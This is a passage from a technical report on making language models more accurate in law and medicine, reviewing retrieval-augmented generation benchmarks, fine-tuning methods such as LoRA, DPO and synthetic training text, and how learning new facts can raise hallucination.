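A later test of different products had better results. In Vals' *VLAIR* (2025), law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) were 78% to 81% accurate when they gave an answer, and ChatGPT with web search was 80% accurate. On an overall score that also covered sources and style, the AI products got 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without AI got 69%. The specialised tools' main advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources,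 where they scored 6 points higher.

Each question specified the jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the main difficulties that Magesh and colleagues had found. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions. The results do not include Westlaw or LexisNexis. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Some participants are also Vals customers. The published scores may therefore overstate how well legal research products perform in general.

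Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, avoided the problem of access by building eight systems themselves. They paired two retrievers, BM25 and an embedding model called E5, with four language models, and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code in French. They counted an answer as hallucinated if the evidence did not support every claim in it. GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest rates overall, 20% on the regulation and 8% on the civil code. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, reached 48% and 46% with whichever retriever did worse on each. The choice of retriever mattered even for GPT-5, the strongest model, whose rate on the regulation rose from 20% to 36% with E5.

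Counting whole answers makes the rates look high. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer on the regulation, and only 1.5% of them lacked support. If such errors fell at random, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 ≈ 24%

which is close to the 20% measured. The exact rates are uncertain, however. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count that should include only claims the evidence contradicts, yet for this system on the civil code it comes out higher, at 17% instead of 8%.

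Lawyers continue to submit such errors to courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says the errors are easy to miss because the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools wrote plausible text and cited real cases that did not support it.

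### Medical questions, stage by stage

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, traced errors through each stage of a RAG system. They tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024, so the results are only indirect evidence about today's best models. Each model answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from patients on an online consultation site, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

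The retriever, MedCPT, was built for biomedical text and returned 16 passages per question from research articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements about the passages, the citations and the answers. Each question had a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that a complete answer needs.

The search caused the largest loss. Only 22% of the passages supported any must-have statement, and for 31% of the questions, no passage did. Together, the 16 passages covered an average of 33% of the must-have statements, and 26% for the exam questions, whose long case histories make poor search queries.

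A typical question had about 3.5 relevant passages, but GPT-4o then cited only 1.8 of them and Llama 1.2. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones (2.6 for GPT-4o and 1.6 for Llama). Llama also added references of its own, which made up 38% of its citations. The researchers could not verify 77% of these added references, and many had invented titles or authors.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were correct fell by less than 2 points for each model. GPT-4o's 6-point drop is only 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factually correct, so the study is stronger evidence that retrieval did not help than that it did harm.

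Completeness shows more clearly what happened. The table gives the share of must-have statements that the answers contained, first without retrieval and then with it:

| Result of the search | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supported the statement and the answer cited it | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| A passage supported it but the answer did not cite it | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
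| No passage supported it | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Retrieval improved the answers when the models received the right passage and used it. When the search missed a fact, the models were more likely to leave it out than when they answered without retrieval.

Some of the errors are easy to trace to the retrieved text. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and a film of the same name, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how much Advil is safest to take at one time. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies used that as their standard dose, though for other purposes. When asked how long "this year's flu" usually lasts, both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval but the length of the flu season with it.

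### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first was a filter that removes irrelevant passages before the model answers. Without training, GPT-4o filtered poorly, keeping only 32% of the relevant passages, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' labels. This raised the share it kept from 57% to 66%. The second was to have the model draft an answer and then search with that draft, much as in HyDE, which raised the share of retrieved passages that the filter judged relevant from 13% to 32%.

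They tested the repairs on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, supplying between 1 and 32 passages. The table shows Llama's accuracy without retrieval, and its best result at any number of passages with ordinary retrieval and with both repairs:

| Question set | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 66.0% | 76.2% |
| MMLU | 73.8% | 76.4% | 80.0% |
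| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The two repairs together raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points over no retrieval. The largest gain was on MedMCQA, where ordinary retrieval with 32 passages alone had added 9 points. The repairs made the clearest difference on MedQA, where ordinary retrieval had lowered accuracy. Each retrieval score is the best of six settings, chosen after seeing the results, so it is somewhat higher than it would be on new questions.

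Retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve results on the other three sets, where GPT-4o already scored 86% to 93% without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams with a strong model should test on a small sample whether retrieval helps. Replacing MedCPT with BM25 or a newer embedding model did not consistently help.

### Assistants that search the web

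A hospital or publisher chooses the documents its system searches, but a general assistant has to find sources on the open web. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested this with 500 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, taken from their set of 950 to limit the cost. Another model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

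The assistant had to cite a source for each factual claim. A model judge then looked up the source, reading full documents where necessary, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, where answers rarely cite sources, the judge instead counted a whole answer as a hallucination if it used non-existent packages or functions. Two people who checked about 120 claims on research papers agreed with the judge on 88% of its verdicts about content, and with each other on 92.5%.

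This definition is strict. A true statement with the wrong reference counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode ("GPT-5.2-thinking") were:

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
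| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus 4.5's rate on programming rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. Most of the legal questions came from Magesh and colleagues' set, but the rates cannot be compared with those of the commercial tools because one study counts claims and the other counts answers.

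Search was much better at preventing invented references than at ensuring that sources were reported correctly. On the research questions, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

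One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. The models could therefore attribute details to a paper after reading only its title and summary. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, so part of the gap between them may come from the kinds of sources they chose.

Models also repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first answer later in the same conversation, because they receive their earlier answers as context. Starting a new conversation is a simple way to remove these errors.

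Both models have much stronger successors. Fan and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer errors even without search, with average error rates of 85% for GPT-5-nano, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Current models would probably do better than these. Models are likely to improve more slowly at matching each claim to its source than at avoiding invented references, because matching requires them to open and read the whole document.

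Language models with web search already answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Fan and colleagues cite scores of 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search on SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have one short, undisputed answer. About 3% of the reference answers are thought to be wrong, so little room for improvement remains.

### Why retrieval helps in one setting and harms in another

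Retrieval helps most when the model does badly without it. In Fan and colleagues' test, both models improved most on research papers and medical guidelines, where at least 74% of their claims had failed without search. GPT-4o did not improve on the medical exams that it could already pass comfortably. By Pandey's formula for the net change, retrieval could spoil many of such a model's right answers but could correct only a few wrong ones.

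The search also has to find enough of what the answer needs. The medical results allow a rough estimate of how much is enough. Suppose retrieval raises the chance of including a fact by g points when the model finds and cites a supporting passage, and lowers it by l points when no passage supports the fact. Leaving aside passages that the model received but did not cite, retrieval breaks even when the share of facts it finds and cites is

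l / (g + l)

For GPT-4o, g was 3.5 and l was 2.1, which puts the break-even point at about 38%. For Llama, g was 6.4 and l was 6.5, which puts it at about 50%. The actual share was roughly a quarter, below both break-even points, so completeness fell for both models. The answer to a SimpleQA question is a single fact that appears plainly on many web pages, and the share is close to 100%.

Each additional fact in an answer lowers the chance that the whole answer is right, just as each additional passage does when a question needs several. In law, a passage must also come from the right jurisdiction and still be valid.

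A nurse who asks a hospital's AI assistant for belvostat's maximum dose needs one fact from one current page, which a good search should find. A doctor who describes a patient with three illnesses and asks the same assistant for a treatment plan needs many facts, some of which the search will probably miss. To answer the doctor, the assistant should search separately for each illness and drug, and state which parts of the plan have no source.

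## Training a model on domain text and questions

Retrieval helps a model only when the search finds something useful. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every answer, even when the search finds nothing. Its results vary widely. In some experiments, small models learned thousands of obscure facts, but many published medical models answer medical questions no better than the general models they came from.

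### Three kinds of training

Continued pretraining repeats the original pretraining on text from one field. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, a method for adding private knowledge to a model, write the loss for a document with tokens u₁, u₂ and so on as

loss = −Σ_t log p(u_t | u₁…u_{t−1})

and average it over all the documents. Every token counts equally. In a 300-token passage from the hospital's drug guide, belvostat's maximum dose may take up a single token, while the other 299 carry the guide's vocabulary and phrasing. According to Li and colleagues, this stage gives a model the field's terminology, ways of writing and recurring patterns.

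Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a question x and a desired answer y, and the loss covers only the answer:

loss = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁…y_{t−1})

If the answer to a training question is "20 mg a day", the dose is one of about four tokens, so training concentrates much more on that fact than it would with domain text. The example questions and answers also set the style of the model's answers.

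This training can greatly improve a model's answers without adding much knowledge. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion weights fine-tuned on examples and rankings written by people. Raters preferred its answers to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. The smaller model almost certainly stored fewer facts, but it followed instructions better.

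In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes each answer more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = score of the answer − average score of the group

To reward factual answers, the hospital could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong one. Suppose the model answers the belvostat question four times, with 20 mg once, 40 mg twice and "I don't know" once. The average score is −1.25, so the advantages are 2.25 for 20 mg, −1.75 for each 40 mg and 1.25 for the abstention. Training then makes both the right answer and the abstention more likely. But if the model writes 40 mg all four times, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing. This kind of training can therefore make a model better at using information it already has and at abstaining, but it is a poor way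 to teach a new dose.

*LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that reinforcement learning gets only about one bit of information from each scored answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning gets information from every token. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each would supply about 320,000 bits. The experiments used mathematics because a program can easily check the answers. For open-ended medical questions, the scores have to come from reference answers, lists of required facts or a model judge, and any bias in the judge affects the training.

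Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler method that needs only pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same question. If p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant, often about 0.1. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "20 mg" and halves that of "40 mg", the loss falls to 0.63. To use DPO for factual accuracy, a team pairs right answers with wrong ones, or abstentions with wrong guesses. If it instead asks people which answer they like better, it may end up training for style.

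### Training with LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete new copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights form large tables called matrices. For a matrix W₀, LoRA uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where r is the rank, which sets the size of the addition, and α is a constant. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so the number of trained values is

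4,096 · 16 + 16 · 4,096 = 131,072

or 0.8% of the original. The product BA is as large as W₀ and can change every weight in it, but it cannot change them independently, because each of its rows is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. B starts out as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

For GPT-3, LoRA reduced the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one setup, the file for each tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hospital could therefore keep one copy of a model and a small adapter for each department. It could also add an adapter's weight update, BA, to the model's original weights, W₀, before use, so that the tuned model answers as quickly as the original.

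Whether LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning depends on the amount of new information. Thinking Machines Lab compared ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, but performed worse when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning; this rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

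The choice of which matrices get an adapter also matters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, adapters on the layers that process each token separately did better than attention adapters with about the same number of trained values. A team disappointed with LoRA should check the learning rate and the choice of layers before switching to full fine-tuning.

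An adapter can store only a limited number of new facts. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on invented phone-book entries. At each rank, accuracy fell once there were too many entries, and lower-rank adapters reached that point with fewer entries. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight when the training text was random. At that rate, the 131,072 values in the example would hold about 65 kilobytes, though an adapter may store a different amount per weight.

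*Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026) shows how rank affects learning in QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights less precisely to save memory. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers about 14 small cities whose names they had replaced with codes. On reworded questions about the same facts, the model scored 79% at rank 8 and 93% at rank 16, though it lost more of its general ability at the higher rank. Full fine-tuning reached only 76%, perhaps because the two methods used different training settings. When the researchers trained the same model on mathematics instead, full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16 and 32 all scored between 42% and 43%. Improving a skill the model already has seems to need much less capacity than storing new facts.

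Raising a LoRA adapter's rank does not guarantee that the adapter will use it. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that the changes an adapter learns often have an effective rank far below the configured rank. LoRA can still work for continued pretraining if the rank is high enough. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), higher-rank adapters matched or slightly beat full training when updating a small model's knowledge of events.

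### Why one wording is not enough

A model can memorise a sentence and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. They trained a small language model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people. They tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had been trained on hundreds of times.

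| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, differently worded, facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in random orders | 70% |
| Five, differently worded and in random orders | 96.6% |

When the training data had only one biography per person, the model could complete the text almost perfectly but could not use it to answer questions. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the data, did no better. The only fact it could often recall was the birth date, which always came directly after the name, and it recalled that 33% of the time.

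To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's hidden state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy for the employer was only 2% just after the name and stayed near that level until the word before the employer, where it reached almost 100%. The model had learned to predict the employer from the combination of birth date, hometown and university, which a question that gives only the name does not supply. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier predicted nearly every fact correctly straight after the name, because the name was the only clue common to every version.

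The same could happen with the hospital's drug guide. If the dose always follows the same sentence about how belvostat works, the model may link the dose to that sentence rather than to the drug.

Mixing questions into the training from the start also helped. When the model trained on one biography per person, together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. This result suggests training on documents and questions together, rather than on documents first and questions afterwards, as teams often do.

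These models were tiny and were trained only on biographies, so the exact percentages do not carry over to real assistants. But later experiments with ordinary models of 8 billion weights found the same basic problem.

### Writing new training text from a small collection

A hospital's protocols may state each fact only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write enough varied text about such a collection for a model to learn its contents. They used 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how each pair and group of three are related. The document is kept in the model's context to prevent it from inventing facts.

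The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of listed items. A document with 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. If a page of the drug guide mentions belvostat's risk to the kidneys in one paragraph and the weaker kidneys of patients over 75 in another, EntiGraph would produce a text that connects the two.

This produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of the original. After continued pretraining on them, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 56.2% of 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the collection without access to the documents, up from 39.5%. Random guessing among the four choices would score 25%. Continued pretraining on the original documents alone slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Training on paraphrases raised it, but much more slowly as the amount of text grew than training on the synthetic text did, so the researchers stopped at 38 million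 tokens of paraphrases.

Yang and colleagues also explain why the gains shrink as the amount of text increases. Their simplified model treats knowledge as links between pairs of items. Training on the original documents teaches a share p of all possible links, and a further share C can be worked out by combining links that the documents state. After t synthetic texts,

accuracy ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ_k μ(k) · (1 − a_k)^t)

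where a_k is the chance that one new text spells out a missing link of type k, and μ(k) is the share of missing links of that type. If every link had a chance of 0.001, the first 1,000 texts would supply 63% of the missing links, the next 1,000 another 23% and the third 1,000 only 9%. Accuracy can never exceed p + C, because the method cannot produce facts that do not follow from the documents.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to study each document. It first proposes strategies suited to the text, such as a timeline for a historical article, a quiz or an analogy, and then writes new training text using each one. The researchers compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, generating about 4 billion words with each. The tests were 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia and a set of questions about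 companies' financial reports:

| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Financial reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, told what the test was like | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| None, but with the right document supplied | 65.9% | 44.4% |

On questions about Wikipedia facts, the trained model did as well without the document as the original model did with the document in its prompt. That comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the original was a base model with little training in answering questions. A larger, post-trained Llama scored 90.6% with the document. On the financial questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, supplying the document worked far better than any of the training.

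Training on the quiz questions led to a lower score than training on the Active Reading texts, and Lin and colleagues think this is because the questions were less varied. The questions and paraphrases generated from a document repeated much of the same wording, while the Active Reading texts differed more from one another. Missing facts do not explain the lower score, since the quiz questions covered the tested facts slightly more completely than the Active Reading texts did.

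A model training on a small collection of documents can benefit from seeing the material in several formats. In Back and colleagues' tests on 15 research papers, Llama 3.1 8B's average score from a judge was 3.2 when it trained on the papers alone, 5.9 with generated questions and answers, and 6.8 with a mixture of the papers, summaries, rewrites and questions. The mixture contained about four times as much text as the papers. Qwen3-8B scored only slightly higher with the mixture than with the questions and answers (5.6 against 5.4).

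The evidence is mixed on whether a stronger model should write the training text. Back and colleagues got better results with text from GPT-4.1 than with text from Llama 3.1 8B. But in Lin and colleagues' test, the 8B model reached 66% after training on its own text and 62% after training on text from a model nearly nine times as large. A team could generate a small batch with each model and compare the results. It should also check a sample against the source, since the model will be trained on any wrong dose in the generated text.

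The amount of training needed rises steeply with the size of the collection. To cover all of Wikipedia, Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles, about 167,000 per article. They trained on these tokens four times, along with an equal amount of general text, for a total of 8 trillion training tokens. Yang and colleagues put the entire pretraining of leading open models of 2024 at about 15 trillion. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3% for the 8B model before this training and close to the 24.9% of a model with 671 billion weights. GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on the same test.

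### Choosing the data and when to stop

The training text should resemble what the model will read and write. Many medical models have been trained mainly on research articles, which differ greatly from clinical notes full of abbreviations and grammatical errors. Removing superseded documents matters even more than it does for retrieval, because a hospital cannot delete an old leaflet from a model's weights as it can from a search index.

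The amount of text depends on the goal. The medical model Meditron was trained on 46.7 billion tokens and the legal model SaulLM-7B on 30 billion, according to Yang and colleagues. Supervised fine-tuning uses far less, usually thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Careful selection can reduce that number. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work on medical models in which a well-chosen 1% of the examples did as well as the full set.

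Most teams mix in general text so that the model keeps its other abilities. Lin and colleagues made general text 10% of the mixture for their small collections. When they added other Wikipedia articles to the training, the model's score on the original facts fell sharply. Its answers were still plausible, such as naming Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he won in a different year. Raising the learning rate thirtyfold and increasing general text to nearly half of the mixture restored the score, even though the amount of training on the target documents stayed the same. Lin and colleagues do not know why general text helped the model learn specific facts.

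Another way to preserve general abilities is to merge the weights of the trained model with those of the original assistant, as Doll and colleagues did. Neither method is certain to work. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a medical model that was trained from scratch because improving a finished model's medical ability without weakening its general ability had proved hard.

Many teams decide when to stop training by watching perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and falls as the model predicts the text better. But *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) points out that perplexity cannot distinguish learning a text's style from learning its facts. A lower perplexity on the drug guide may only mean that the model has learned the guide's phrasing.

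Doll and colleagues measured style and knowledge separately. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on German medical web pages and tested each at 18 points along the way. A judge model compared their free-text answers with those of the original models, and multiple-choice exams tested their knowledge. To each series of results, the researchers fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, such as

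gain after n tokens = G · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where G is the eventual gain and τ sets how quickly it arrives. The typical model reached 90% of its gain in the judge's ratings after 1.7 billion tokens, but needed 3.5 billion to reach 90% of its gain on the exams. With this curve, a team that stopped at 1.7 billion tokens because the ratings had levelled off would get only about two-thirds of the eventual gain in knowledge. The difference in speed is uncertain, since only six models had usable curves for both measures and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

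The hospital can set aside several hundred test questions before training starts so that it doesn't have to rely on ratings. Some should cover facts from the training examples in new wording, and others should require combining two of those facts. If the model can answer only the wordings it trained on, it has memorised sentences and needs more varied training text. If it does well on new wordings but stops improving, the hospital can end the training.

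### Accuracy compared with the original model

The fairest way to test a domain model is to compare it with the exact model it came from. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They used 22 sets of questions, eight of them based on clinical notes. They chose the prompt that suited each model best and counted a win only when it was unlikely to be due to chance.

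In the comparisons on clinical notes, the medical models beat the models they were adapted from 26.7% of the time, tied 16.7% of the time and did significantly worse 56.7% of the time when the prompt included three worked examples. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong and Garg, 2024), covered seven language models but no questions based on clinical notes. In that version, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

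To test whether the medical models were still better starting points for further training, the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions. The medical models then outperformed the others by an average of 1.6% on exam-style questions, but did no better on clinical notes.

Weak comparisons may explain why the developers of these models had reported improvements. Jeong and colleagues looked at the original papers on nine medical models or model families. Three did not compare the medical model with the general model it was built from, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Using one fixed prompt for both models can also favour the medical model, especially if its developers wrote the prompt. A hospital that evaluates a vendor's medical model should ask which general model it came from and run both on its own questions.

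These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer results also show modest gains that tend to shrink as models get larger. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), training on German medical text improved every model tested, but the model with 24 billion weights gained only 1.57% on average, less than the smaller ones. In Doll and colleagues' study, exam results clearly improved for two of the eight models, while the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored slightly lower after training than before.

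Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models have already learned much of the public medical literature, possibly from the same articles. This would also explain why the synthetic-text experiments found much larger gains, since both used obscure material the models had learned little about. The hospital can therefore expect little improvement from training a strong model on medical textbooks. Its own protocols are a better candidate because no general model has been trained on them, but the training text will need to state each fact in them in many different ways.

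### Better wording without better knowledge

Domain training can make answers more relevant to their readers even when the model learns few new facts. In Doll and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini judged the answers and, for most of the models, preferred the trained version's to the original's. It also compared the models with the next larger one in the same family. Qwen2.5 7B's score against the untrained 14B model rose from 0.26 to 0.46 after training, where 0.5 means equal quality. Part of that gain probably came from training on German medical language, which the larger model had not received.

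Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement reached their highest levels early, while the factuality score kept improving until the end of training and closely followed the exam results. Another measure, which needs no judge, tracked how far each model's choice of words had moved from the original model's. For the typical model, 90% of that change had happened by 1.9 billion tokens, at about the same time as the ratings improved. At this stage, a model's answers can read like a German doctor's even though its medical knowledge has barely improved.

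The judge's general preference would also be a risky reward for reinforcement learning, because a model could earn most of it by adopting the right tone. Doll and colleagues recommend tying rewards to specific content. They tested such a measure on 180 health conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians had listed what a good answer should contain. Only two of the eight models scored higher than their originals, and those two had also made the clearest gains on the exams.

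Doll and colleagues could not find any available medical experts to rate the answers. They therefore relied on another language model's ratings to measure the improvement in relevance, and those ratings may not reflect what is needed on a German ward.

The hospital can run a better test with its own experts. Two pharmacists and two nurses could compare answers from the original and fine-tuned models without knowing which is which. They would rate correctness separately from local terminology, length and fit with the patient's situation. They could then repeat the comparison with the gold passage supplied to both models, which would remove most of the difference in knowledge. If the raters still prefer the fine-tuned model, the training has improved how it answers. If their preference disappears, the model's advantage was mainly in the facts it had learned, and the hospital could try supplying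 those by retrieval.

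## How fine-tuning can make a model less accurate

If the hospital's training works, the model can answer questions about the protocols, but it may also start to give wrong answers to questions about drugs that it used to answer correctly. Researchers have produced this side effect in many controlled experiments and have found ways to reduce it, each with a drawback.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

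Much of this research builds on an experiment in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the facts into four groups:

| Group | The model's answers before fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts, wrong with others |
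| Weakly known | Never right as the model's first choice, but sometimes right when it samples less likely answers |
| Unknown | Never right |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, one of Google's PaLM 2 series, on mixtures of facts it could already recall and facts it could not. It learned the new facts more slowly, and as it learned them, its errors on facts it could previously recall rose roughly in proportion. Stopping the training early or removing the new facts from the data reduced this increase in errors.

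In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with only highly known and unknown facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 of each, using short questions such as which country a place is in. They then tested the model on highly known facts of the same kinds that were not in the training data. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination because the model had answered those questions correctly before fine-tuning.

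In the first one or two passes through the data, the model mainly learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the new facts, that accuracy fell to 78%, and it stopped falling once the model had learned nearly all of them. When the researchers trained the model only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed level and ended at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

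Facts that the model knew less securely suffered more. Accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

### Three explanations and a test that separates them

Fine-tuning may make a model less accurate by teaching it to answer even when it lacks the relevant information, because every training example rewards an answer. New facts could also replace old ones if the model's capacity is limited, or interfere with what it has stored about similar things.

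To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If habit were the cause, both kinds should do equal damage, because the model practises answering equally often with each. If capacity were the cause, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever the places are called. If interference were the cause, the damage should depend on the names.

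The model learned all the invented facts in every run. A million name-like places lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points, while a million random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. The researchers also made names in between by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, the loss followed how similar the model's internal representations of the invented names were to those of real cities before training:

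| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the loss, at least for places. The type of answer made little difference. With a million name-like places, the loss was 38 points when the answers were real countries and 41 when they were random codes.

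A simple formula shows how interference could work. Let k be the list of numbers that represents a subject inside the model and u the list that represents an answer. One training step on a new subject j, with answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

change = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · (k_j · k_h)

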